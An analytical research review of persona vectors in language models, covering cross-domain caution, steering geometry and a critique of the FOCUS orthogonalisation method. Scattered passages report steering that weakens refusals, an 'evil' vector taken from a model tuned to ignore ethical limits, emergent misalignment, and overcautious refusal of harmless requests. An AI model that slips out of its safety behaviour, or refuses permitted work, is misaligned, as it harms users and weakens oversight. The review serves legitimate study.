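The refusal counts may partly reflect wording. Ibrahim and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI". The search might have missed gentler refusals from warm models, and some of the phrases also appear when a model lacks the information to answer. On a collection of openly harmful requests, where another model judged the responses, the warm versions refused about as often as the originals.

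The loss of accuracy was more consistent. Warm training raised errors on the medical questions by 8.6 percentage points on average, and the warm models agreed with users' false beliefs more often. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the decline. The friendly tone learned in everyday conversation carried over into medicine, but the clearest result was a loss of reliability, with no consistent change in caution.

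### What ordinary medical training does

Two studies give little support to the assumption that medical training makes a model cautious. The idea that a medical model would be too timid with money depends on that assumption.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real questions from patients. Three judge models looked for six kinds of risky language, such as dosing instructions or unqualified claims, and rated each instance from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if the patient acted on it. The average risk score was almost the same for every model, between 1.24 and 1.43.

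The kinds of risk did change in the medical models. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, whose pretraining continued on medical text, gave fewer risky instructions about dangerous drugs than their general counterparts but made more overconfident claims. When asked about a treatment for a vaginal infection, BioMistral twice made a firm statement about genital warts, which the patient had not mentioned. The third medical model, Med42, which was trained on clinical instructions, gave less risky dosing advice than the general model and was no more overconfident.

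These differences are hard to translate into a decision threshold. BioMistral scored lower for risky statements about urgency, but that category includes both "call an ambulance" and "this can wait". A lower score could mean fewer false alarms, less false reassurance or less advice about timing. The judges also agreed poorly about overconfidence, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. The general model compared with OpenBioLLM was smaller and had a different design, so medical training may not explain the gap between them.

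*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* reports a larger comparison, between 14 medical models and their general counterparts. The researchers gave each model harmful instructions for a care robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models did so 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

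The results depended on who did the training. The UltraMedical models were safer than the models they came from, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, and the 27-billion-parameter version was safer. Since the paired comparison covers only harmful instructions, it can't show whether medical training also made the models refuse more harmless ones.

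A short prompt changed one of these medical models far more than medical training changed most of them. Adding reminders to be a responsible AI raised the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 7% to 96.3%. Most of the other models given the reminders changed much less.

Both studies covered only medicine, so neither can show how medical training affects financial advice. But if such training doesn't reliably make a model careful with patients, it is unlikely to make the model cautious in general, including about trading.

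## Why would personas be linked inside the model?

A model that learns to give unsafe medical advice also gives unsafe advice about home repair, so something inside it must connect the two. One possibility is that persona vectors overlap, so that pushing a model along one also pushes it along another. Personas might also lie along a common axis, with careful characters towards one end. Or the model may infer what kind of person is speaking from a role or from its training examples, and fill in the rest of the character. These explanations could all be true at once, but they make different predictions about how a doctor persona would answer a question about shares.

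### Overlapping directions

The cosine between two vectors measures how closely they point the same way. It is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that a "doctor" vector and a "caution" vector have a cosine of 0.3, and scale both to a length of 1. If the model's activity had only two numbers, caution could be (1, 0) and doctor (0.3, 0.954). Steering by 10 units along the doctor vector then adds

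$$10 \times (0.3,\ 0.954) = (3,\ 9.54)$$

to the activity. The first number is the movement along caution, so the model has moved 3 units towards caution although nobody asked for any. In general, steering by $s$ units along one vector moves the activity by $s\cos\theta$ along another, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

Steering adds the same 3 units whether the question is about chest pain or shares, so an overlap could carry a doctor's caution into answers about trading. A cosine of 0.3 would also be very unlikely to arise by chance. Each list of activity in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

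The doctor and caution vectors are invented, but *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured real overlaps between ten personality vectors in Qwen 2.5. The cosine was 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly perpendicular).

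To see how much an overlap matters in practice, the researchers steered the model only towards "nervous" and had a judge model score its answers from 0 to 100 on both traits.

| Strength of "nervous" steering | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At full strength, the nervous score rose by 83.8 points and the careless score by 15.4, or 18% as much. Side effects like this also added up. When the researchers steered towards "inventive" and "nervous" together, the careless score rose by the sum of its increases when they steered towards each separately.

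Steering along the "nervous" vector raises carelessness much less than the geometry suggests. If the two vectors are about equally long, steering at strength 2 along "nervous" moves the model's activity in the careless direction by 1.2 times the length of the "careless" vector. Adding the careless vector at strength 1 raised the careless score to about 84, but the nervous vector never raised it above 18.2. Either the nervous vector is a good deal shorter, or the rest of it reduces carelessness, perhaps because nervous people in the training text also double-check things.

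Two persona vectors can overlap and still have opposite effects on caution. Feng and colleagues also gave the steered models a standard set of harmful requests. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of them. Steering towards "careless" raised this to 29.1%, while steering towards "nervous" lowered it to 21.1%, even though the two vectors overlap. These differences are modest, and the test included no harmless requests. Still, a persona vector's cosine of 0.6 with a reckless one would not have been enough to predict whether it made this model more or less cautious.

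### Low cosines and shared preferences

A low cosine doesn't prove that two personas are independent, either. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to choose. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's activity, and its weights form a vector. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used its choices to score each task. They did this for the default Assistant and for six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty.

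The seven probe vectors barely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.31. But a probe trained on one persona predicted another persona's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. Similar preferences don't explain this. The evil persona's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), yet the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24.

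Two vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still carry the same information. Suppose two numbers in the model's activity always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first has the vector (1, 0), and a probe that reads only the second has the vector (0, 1). The cosine between the vectors is zero, but the probes make identical predictions.

Persona vectors are less prone to this problem, because a difference between averages would include both numbers. A low cosine between persona vectors is therefore somewhat better evidence of separation than a low cosine between probes, but it isn't proof. If a later layer adds the two numbers to set the model's level of caution, steering along either one will change that level.

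The shared direction also affects behaviour. Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference vector to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of the other. Averaged over the six personas, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when steered most strongly against it and about 95% of the time when steered most strongly towards it.

The researchers built this vector from ordinary choices between tasks, without using refusals, yet it also changed Gemma's willingness to answer. Steering one way raised its compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way cut its compliance with benign prompts from 100% to 70%, and with sensitive ones to 35%. That looks a lot like a change in the threshold for refusing, although this test used only 20 prompts.

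However, personas can share this machinery without sharing an attitude to risk. Steering along the Assistant's vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil, but it didn't make the Assistant evil. The direction seems to represent something like "what this character wants", which differs between characters. A doctor persona and a trader persona could both use it and still have quite different risk thresholds.

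The sharing may not extend to every persona created by fine-tuning. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into Qwen 3.5, which has 122 billion parameters, probes hardly transferred between that persona and the default Assistant (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the original model did carry over to fine-tuned characters. Model size, the character or the training method might explain the difference.

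### A map of 275 roles

If many personas had a component along one common axis, they would overlap even if they were otherwise unrelated. Two personas that each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the axis, and nothing else in common, have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other.

Lu and colleagues found an axis of this kind when they mapped their 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers kept the answers that a judge model rated as in character and averaged the model's internal activity for those answers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

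The strongest direction was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and hermits were at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the analysts' end of this direction, but towards the middle of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average activity over the roles.

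Several professional roles are close to the Assistant. Lawyer is one of the 50 closest, and the prompts for a test of those 50 also include a judge, a psychologist, an economist and a statistician. Physicians and traders are probably close to it too.

The axis therefore doesn't explain well why a model would be too bold in medicine and too timid in finance. It separates professionals from theatrical characters, but explaining Wang and colleagues' claim in *FOCUS* requires something that separates cautious professionals from bold ones. If the doctor and trader personas both lie near the Assistant end, the model's position on the axis changes little when it switches between them.

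A weaker direction in Qwen looks more promising. It has healers and caregivers at one end and hackers, spies and smugglers at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it "empathetic" to "blunt". It has no close match in Gemma.

The Assistant Axis may still matter for caution if a persona pulls the model away from its default. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, and the strongest direction ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. "Calm" and "methodical" were near the conscientious end, and "flippant" and "mercurial" were near the impulsive end. The overlaps in Feng and colleagues' vectors fit this pattern, with "calm" and "dependable" on one side and "careless" on the other.

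Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the default Assistant persona leads to harmful answers. They put a model into a role, asked it an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. Models whose first answer lay further from the Assistant on the axis gave more harmful answers to that request. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

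The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the role matters as well as the distance. Because the follow-up requests were all harmful, the results can't show whether a persona changed the model's threshold for refusing or its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Which clinical habits come by default

A model's default character already includes many habits of a good clinician. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) audited 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits described clinicians, eight described primary-school teachers, nine described AI agents that carry out tasks, and the other 19 were general.

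The researchers scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering, and sorted the traits into three groups. A trait was "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. It was "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. It was "intractable" if it started low and steering raised it little, or if the researchers couldn't build a usable vector for it.

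Six clinician traits were natural in both models: empathy, trustworthiness, emotional containment (staying calm when a patient is distressed), epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), owning up to mistakes, and noticing when a patient has lost trust. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged all six desirable. The nine agent traits and most of the teaching traits, such as patience and gentleness, were also natural in both models. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that helpful professionals lie near the default Assistant.

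The psychologist judged ten clinician traits undesirable, including those most relevant to caution. A "risk-averse" clinician refers too many people elsewhere, for example someone who is stressed at work and has trouble unwinding at night. An "over-pathologizing" clinician treats ordinary distress as a disorder. "Premature reassurance" is closer to the opposite error, in which the clinician tells people they will be fine before finding out what is wrong.

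Zeng and colleagues write that all ten undesirable traits were steerable, as was one desirable trait, a preference for open-ended questions. That makes 11, but they count only ten steerable clinician traits and one intractable trait in each model. "Risk-averse" was therefore probably steerable, though it could be the exception in one of the models. It was not natural in either, so these models don't seem to refer people too readily by default. "Premature reassurance" was probably steerable too, so a badly chosen clinical persona could push a model towards referring people too readily or reassuring them too soon.

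The audit tested the clinician traits only on questions from imagined patients, so it can't show whether a risk-averse clinician would also be a timid investor. Its labels also depend on the accuracy of its judge, gpt-oss-20b, which was one of the two models under test.

A model can have a trait even if it resists being steered toward it. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to build an "evil" vector, so Zeng and colleagues extracted one from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to ignore ethical limits. When they added this vector to the original model, its average score for evil reached about 62, although scores varied widely between answers. The original model therefore still responded to the vector, even though its safety training had kept it from expressing the trait.

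### What happens when two traits meet

A model with several personas may have more than one active at a time. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards every pair of the 19 general traits, with both vectors at full strength, and compared each trait's score with its score when they steered towards that trait alone.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Both traits stayed strong | One trait dominated | Both traits dropped sharply |
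|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Overall, 64 pairs combined well, one trait dominated in 67, and both traits dropped sharply in 40. Those 40 were all pairs of steerable traits, such as "evil" and "sarcastic". When a steerable trait was paired with a natural one, at worst, one trait dominated.

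Pairs of traits that combined well had a lower average cosine (0.13) than pairs in which both traits dropped (0.24), so overlap doesn't simply make traits reinforce each other. The average was −0.02 for pairs in which one trait dominated. Zeng and colleagues conclude that cosine helps predict how traits combine but is not enough on its own.

Some of the failures may just come from pushing the model too hard, because two vectors that point in similar directions add up to a larger push than two perpendicular ones. The experiments didn't include random vectors of the same total size. None of the pairs included clinician traits, so the interaction between a risk-averse clinician and a bold trader remains untested.

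### Inferring the speaker's character

Geometry alone doesn't explain why personas are connected. Feng and colleagues suggest that the connections they found come from stereotypes in the training text, which often portrays calm people as reliable and outgoing people as careless. When a model learns to predict such text, inferring what kind of person is writing would help it predict the rest of what that person says.

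Anthropic describes the default Assistant as one of many characters the model can play, selected through later training. Three of the company's researchers, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah, set out this idea in a 2026 essay, *The persona selection model*. On this view, a prompt or a training example is evidence about who is speaking.

Such evidence could build up quickly. Suppose a model starts out assigning a 95% probability to its adviser being careful and 5% to its being reckless. It then trains on a piece of dangerous medical advice that a reckless adviser is 50 times as likely to give. The odds of "reckless" rise from 5:95 to 250:95, or a probability of 72%. A second example raises it to 99%. A reckless adviser is also likely to be reckless about home repair, so the model's advice on repairs would get worse without any training on repairs. Training changes weights gradually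 and doesn't perform this calculation, but the result could be similar.

The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment in Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was equally insecure, but writing it for a class doesn't suggest a malicious programmer.

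OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified several features in the model's internal activity that correspond to misaligned personas. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. Inference about character and shared directions are therefore compatible explanations, since the model may represent the speaker's inferred character as a direction that influences its answers on many subjects.

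Lu and colleagues found signs that the Assistant draws on characters learned before a model is trained as an assistant. They took two models trained only to predict text, steered them towards the Assistant end of the axis, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often people with a religious purpose. Some of the caution of a model with no persona prompt may therefore come from the professionals described in its training text.

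Models can also invent details to complete a character. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo, though nothing in the prompt had suggested this.

Qwen's first answer shows why the effect may be weak for expert personas. When models take on a role close to the Assistant, they usually still identify as an AI, for example as a language model that can provide legal advice. They may adopt a profession's vocabulary and knowledge without much of its character. That would fit the results of Stifini and colleagues, whose oncologist prompts changed GPT-5's language but did not significantly change how often its recommendations matched the specialists'.

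Inference about character and simple overlap also predict different behavior. If a doctor vector overlaps with a general caution vector, steering with it should make the model more cautious about everything, including buying shares. If the model is instead imitating doctors, its investment advice should depend on how doctors in the training text handle money. If those doctors are careful with patients but invest like anyone else, the model should do the same. Caution would then carry over mainly to situations where the training text contains little about how doctors behave, and the model falls back on a general idea of a careful person.

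## Can persona vectors be separated by subtracting what they share?

If a doctor vector makes a model cautious about stocks because it overlaps with other persona vectors, subtracting the overlap might prevent this. Wang and colleagues try this in FOCUS. They subtract what experts in general have in common from their vectors for finance, law and medicine, then train a gate to choose among the results. Their model answers slightly more questions correctly with the subtraction than without it. However, simple geometry shows that the vectors can still overlap afterwards.

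The method relies on a common assumption about steering. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), researchers can change two features of a model independently only if the features' directions are orthogonal (perpendicular). In one of the paper's examples of overlap, steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it less cautious about harmful requests, refusing fewer of them.

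### Building the vectors

For each field, Wang and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet the name of an expert, a short description of the expert's traits and some sample questions. Claude then writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt that brings out the expert's behaviour and one that suppresses it.

The target model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, then answers 20 questions from the field's training data, ten times with each kind of prompt. The researchers filter the answers and use the two batches to compute a persona vector at layer 20. They build a fourth vector, for experts in general, from broader prompts and questions covering all three fields.

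These vectors contrast experts with non-experts, so the medical vector contains caution only to the extent that the model writes more cautiously as a medical expert than as a non-expert.

The next step is orthogonalisation. Let $q$ be the general-expert vector scaled to a length of 1, and let $v$ be the vector for one field. The new vector is

$$v' = v - (q \cdot v)\,q$$

The product $q \cdot v$ is how far $v$ extends in the general direction $q$. Subtracting that much of $q$ from $v$ gives $v'$, which has nothing left in that direction. If $q$ is (1, 0, 0) and the medical vector is (1, 0.8, 0.6), the product is 1 and the new vector is (0, 0.8, 0.6). FOCUS then scales each new vector to a length of 1.

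### A gate that can't choose "none"

The gate is a small network that reads part of the model's activity at layer 20 and assigns a weight to each of the four vectors. The weights are all positive and sum to one. FOCUS adds the weighted mixture to the activity:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + h_{\text{ffn}} + \gamma\,(\alpha_g q_g + \alpha_f q_f + \alpha_l q_l + \alpha_m q_m)$$

Here $h_{\text{in}} + h_{\text{ffn}}$ is what the layer would normally pass on, and the $\alpha$s are the weights for the general, finance, law and medicine vectors. Wang and colleagues set the injection strength, $\gamma$, to 2. If the gate gives the medical vector a weight of 0.9 and the general vector 0.1, the activity moves 1.8 units along the medical vector and 0.2 along the general one.

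Training has two stages, each using half of the roughly 2,000 examples per field. In the first stage, every question belongs to a single field. The model learns to produce the right answer, and a penalty of $-0.2 \log \alpha_k$ trains the gate to give more weight to the vector for the question's field, $k$. The penalty is 0.28 if that vector gets a quarter of the weight and 0.02 if it gets 90%. The second stage mixes in questions that span two fields and drops the penalty, so the gate can learn whatever mixture gives good answers.

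After training, the gate mostly selected the matching vector for questions about finance, law and medicine. For questions about medical ethics, it gave high weights to both the medical and law vectors. The gate can clearly identify a question's subject, as the first stage trained it to do, but all the published examples come from the three fields it was trained on or a combination of them.

A request for a poem or a recipe would still activate some expert persona, because the weights have to sum to one. The other three vectors are perpendicular to the general one, so they can't cancel it. The model always moves exactly $\gamma\alpha_g$ units in the general direction, and $\alpha_g$ is never zero. FOCUS removes general expertise from each field's vector and then adds some of it back through the gate. This lets the gate control the general part separately.

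Wang and colleagues also leave unclear how much of the model FOCUS trains, since they write both that they fine-tune the model and that they train the gate. If training changes the model's original weights as well as the gate, subtracting vectors at one layer would not prevent the kind of spread Mukherjee and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Three more questions right

The medical test is the professional medicine part of MMLU. *MedPAIR* (2025) counts 272 questions in its medical MMLU subset, and the main scores in FOCUS each correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 272.

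| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 272 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 77.94% | 212 |
| Persona prompt | 75.36% | 205 |
| Raw steering | 68.01% | 185 |
| FOCUS | 79.04% | 215 |
| FOCUS without the subtraction | 77.96% | About 212 |
| FOCUS with no vectors added ($\gamma = 0$) | 77.82% | About 212 |

FOCUS therefore answered three more questions correctly than the original model, which is too few to rule out chance. The standard error of a score near 79% on 272 questions is about 2.5 percentage points, or almost seven questions. The comparison is more precise than that because both versions answered the same questions. But even if FOCUS corrected three mistakes and made no new ones, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in four, as often as three coin flips all land the same way.

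FOCUS raised Llama 3 8B's score from 74.25% to 76.70%. The gain is about seven questions, which is more encouraging but still only about one standard error.

The loss of 27 questions with raw steering is too large to be chance, since it would be more than two standard errors from zero even if the two versions had made their mistakes on entirely different questions. The model also lost seven questions with a persona prompt, in line with the losses in general knowledge that Hu and colleagues found. Two methods that act during training, concept ablation and preventative steering, scored below the original model too.

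UltraMedical, a model trained on medical material, got 229 questions right, 14 more than the FOCUS version of Qwen. UltraMedical started from a different model, so the gap can't be attributed to medical training alone. But for a developer who only needs a good score in medicine, UltraMedical is a better option than FOCUS.

### Why raw steering might do so badly

Wang and colleagues blame the poor results of raw steering on entangled personas. However, the medical persona did badly on medical questions, and raw steering lowered accuracy in stock prediction from 50.74% to 44.78%. If the researchers used the matching vector in each field, as seems likely, these are failures within each persona's own field, not evidence of cross-domain coupling, which they didn't test.

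The problem may be that the raw vectors steered the model too strongly. A raw persona vector keeps the length it had when it was extracted, while FOCUS shifts the model's activity by at most about 2 units. Too much strength also hurts FOCUS. Its accuracy in medicine was 78.82% at a strength of 1, 79.04% at 2 and 78.92% at 3, but fell to 72.03% at 5 and 70.95% at 10. Wang and colleagues call this "persona over-reinforcement". They don't report the strength they used for raw steering.

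In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) tried to separate the effects of strength and overlap in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using three vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism. Their pairwise cosine similarities were between 0.74 and 0.87. Part of this overlap probably arises because Deng built each vector by subtracting the activations for the same neutral prompt.

When Deng added all three vectors at 12 consecutive layers, the model's activity grew to up to 3.4 times its normal size and its text became meaningless. The final activity also aligned 34% to 43% less well with each vector than when Deng added that vector alone. On school maths problems, adding the vectors without any constraint cut accuracy from 92% to 4%. Accuracy was 98% when Deng made the vectors perpendicular and kept the activity at its normal size.

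Deng attributes the collapse mainly to the growth in size, and says the overlap causes a weaker effect, a drift in meaning. If Qwen 2.5 behaves similarly, much of FOCUS's advantage over raw steering could come from using short vectors rather than separated ones.

The version of FOCUS without the subtraction is a better comparison, but it may have the same flaw. It uses the original vectors, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they scaled those vectors to a length of 1. If they didn't, removing the subtraction also changed the strength.

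### Finance and law

FOCUS was right 52.47% of the time about whether a stock's price would rise or fall, compared with 50.74% for the original model. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even a large gain in accuracy on this test would not show whether the model had become bolder, because the model only makes a prediction. It doesn't decide how much money to put into a trade or how good the odds must be before making one.

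The biggest gains are in law. On one of the eight legal tests, accuracy rose from 27.02% to 86.38%. The version without the subtraction scored 84.72%, so the subtraction contributed less than 2 of the 59 points. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 78.03%, about 8 points below the top score. It used different training material, which GPT-4o helped produce and people then checked, so those 8 points may not come from the vectors either.

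The best evidence for the subtraction is that it raised accuracy on all 12 tests. The gains were between 0.85 and 1.81 points. If the subtraction made no difference, the chance of 12 gains in 12 tests would be 1 in 4,096, the same as getting 12 heads in a row.

That calculation wrongly treats the tests as independent. All 12 use the same trained model, so one lucky training run could raise every score. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Some of its scores can't come from a single run on 272 questions. For example, it reports 77.96% without the subtraction, but 212 correct answers would give 77.94%. These scores may be averages, but Wang and colleagues don't explain them.

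At least in medicine, the vectors helped only after the subtraction. With the original vectors, FOCUS did about as well as with no vectors. The first training stage mattered more, since FOCUS answered about eight fewer questions correctly without it, compared with only one fewer without the second stage.

None of the 12 tests counts errors of boldness separately from errors of caution, so we can't tell from the scores whether FOCUS moved the model's decision threshold, or in which direction.

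### What the subtraction does to the angles

FOCUS makes each field's vector perpendicular only to the general vector, so the finance, law and medicine vectors can still point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe the resulting vectors as a decoupled, orthogonal set.

Suppose that the first number in each vector stands for general expertise, the second for caution and the third for something else.

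| Vectors before | Cosine before | Vectors after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (1, 0.8, 0.6) and law (1, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.64 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| Medicine (1, 1, 0) and finance (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) | −1 |

In the first pair, the subtraction reduces the overlap but leaves all of the shared caution in place. When the vectors are then scaled to a length of 1, the medical vector moves the model 0.8 units towards caution. Without the subtraction, a medical vector of the same length would move it 0.57 units, because much of that length would represent general expertise. At the same injection strength, FOCUS would therefore make this model's doctor more cautious by removing something unrelated to caution.

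In the second pair, the doctor and the trader are equally expert, but the doctor is cautious and the trader is bold. Their vectors start out perpendicular. Subtracting what they share removes the expertise and leaves only the difference in caution, so the vectors end up exactly opposed. This might work if every question is either purely medical or purely financial. But if someone asks how a hospital should invest its reserves and the gate weights the two vectors equally, they cancel out and leave no specialist persona.

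For any two vectors, the cosine after the subtraction is

$$\cos' = \frac{c_{ab} - c_a c_b}{\sqrt{(1-c_a^2)(1-c_b^2)}}$$

where $c_{ab}$ is the cosine between the two before the subtraction, and $c_a$ and $c_b$ are their cosines with the general vector. Statisticians use the same formula to find the correlation between two quantities after accounting for a third. The answer is zero only if $c_{ab} = c_a c_b$, which means that general expertise accounts for the entire overlap. If the medicine and finance vectors had a cosine of 0.8 with each other and with the general vector, a cosine of 0.44 would remain.

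Wang and colleagues could easily check this by reporting the cosines between their three final vectors. They could also build a vector for caution and measure how much of it each field's vector contains before and after the subtraction.

### Perpendicular vectors still have side effects

The standard procedure for making a set of vectors perpendicular to one another, called Gram–Schmidt, takes the vectors in turn and subtracts from each one the parts that point along those before it. FOCUS applies only the first step, starting with the general vector.

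Going further has some theoretical support. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that changing one feature causes only limited distortion elsewhere if the model's features are almost perpendicular. The proof assumes that the model's activity is a sum of a few such features. A persona vector is a difference between averages, so it may well combine many features. Making two persona vectors perpendicular doesn't make the features in them perpendicular.

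Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the idea on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models up and down each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect of steering is the difference between the ratings after steering up and after steering down, so it can't exceed 4 points.

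The researchers compared the original vectors with five ways of reducing their overlap. The table shows the published results for three versions, averaged over the five traits. "Side effect" here means the largest change in any trait the researchers weren't trying to change.

| Model and vectors | Effect on the intended trait | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
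| Llama 3 8B, large overlaps halved | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B, large overlaps halved | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ministral 8B, fully perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Making the vectors perpendicular, so that they no longer overlapped, barely reduced the side effects. In Llama, steering towards openness lowered neuroticism by 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 before. The answers were also less fluent than in the team's earlier work.

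Some of these side effects may exist only in the ratings. A judge model could easily rate a cheerful, curious answer as agreeable and emotionally stable too, regardless of what changed inside the steered model. If so, the ratings make the coupling look stronger than it is. Counting a model's decisions, such as how many patients it refers, would avoid much of this problem.

The ordinary angle between two vectors may also be the wrong test of whether they can be controlled independently. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that the theory behind independent control assumes the vectors are orthogonal under a "causal inner product", which can give a different angle. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if later layers give the first number twice as much weight, they act like (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine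 of 0.6.

Models can also connect two subjects without using a shared direction. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared vectors for descriptions of water with vectors for temperatures in Gemma 2 2B. Pairs of steps with similar meanings, such as "icy water" to "boiling water" and 1 to 100 °C, were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07.

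Yet the two sets of vectors had a similar layout. When two steps between water words pointed in similar directions, the matching steps between temperatures tended to as well (a correlation of 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels). A model might relate careful and careless doctors to careful and careless traders in the same way, in which case there would be no common vector to subtract. Cowley and colleagues didn't test caution, or whether such a layout affects a model's decisions.

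### Removing only the largest overlaps

Complete separation can also weaken the persona. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues found that strict orthogonalisation of the Big Five vectors made steering substantially less effective, though they don't give figures. They suggest that coherent text depends on some of what the vectors share, and that removing it pushes the vectors away from the model's normal activations.

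They chose selective orthogonalisation instead, which separates two vectors only if their cosine is above 0.5. This separates extraversion and openness, whose cosine is 0.68, but leaves the overlap between agreeableness and conscientiousness, whose cosine is 0.33. For a medical persona, this would mean accepting moderate shared caution to keep the persona working.

The 2026 experiments by the same group seem to contradict the earlier finding, since the fully perpendicular vectors kept most of their effect. Vector length may explain the difference, because subtracting an overlap of 0.68 shortens a vector by 27%, which weakens its effect unless the researchers scale it back up. FOCUS does scale its vectors back up, which should prevent this particular loss.

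In the later experiments, Gram–Schmidt also appeared to fail badly in Llama, where steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3.0 points and steering towards extraversion lowered it by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the procedure handles the vectors. But subtracting overlaps can't reverse a vector, because what remains is always either zero or less than 90 degrees from the original. More likely, the software returned some of the vectors with their signs flipped, as common routines for this calculation often do. The reversed effects were about as strong as the intended ones, which fits that explanation.

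The order in which a developer processes the vectors does matter, though less dramatically. The first vector keeps everything it shares with the others, and the last loses whatever it shares with them. If a developer processed medicine before finance, the doctor vector would keep any caution the two shared and the trader vector would lose it. Reversing the order would leave that caution in the trader vector instead. Some methods avoid this by adjusting all the vectors at once.

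### Setting levels and retraining vectors

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, keep the original vectors but change how they apply them. They describe the model's activity by its coordinates along the trait vectors, which needn't be perpendicular, and set each coordinate to a chosen level instead of adding a push of fixed size. A model that is already cautious enough would therefore get no further push.

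Interference here means how much one trait's score varied when the steering of another trait changed. In Llama 2 7B, interference between strongly related traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, averaged 1.51 with ordinary steering and 0.83 with the new method.

More of that improvement comes from setting levels than from the new coordinates. When the researchers set levels one trait at a time without the coordinates, interference was 0.98 for the first trait they set and 0.36 for the second. With the coordinates, the order doesn't matter, but the second trait is less protected from interference.

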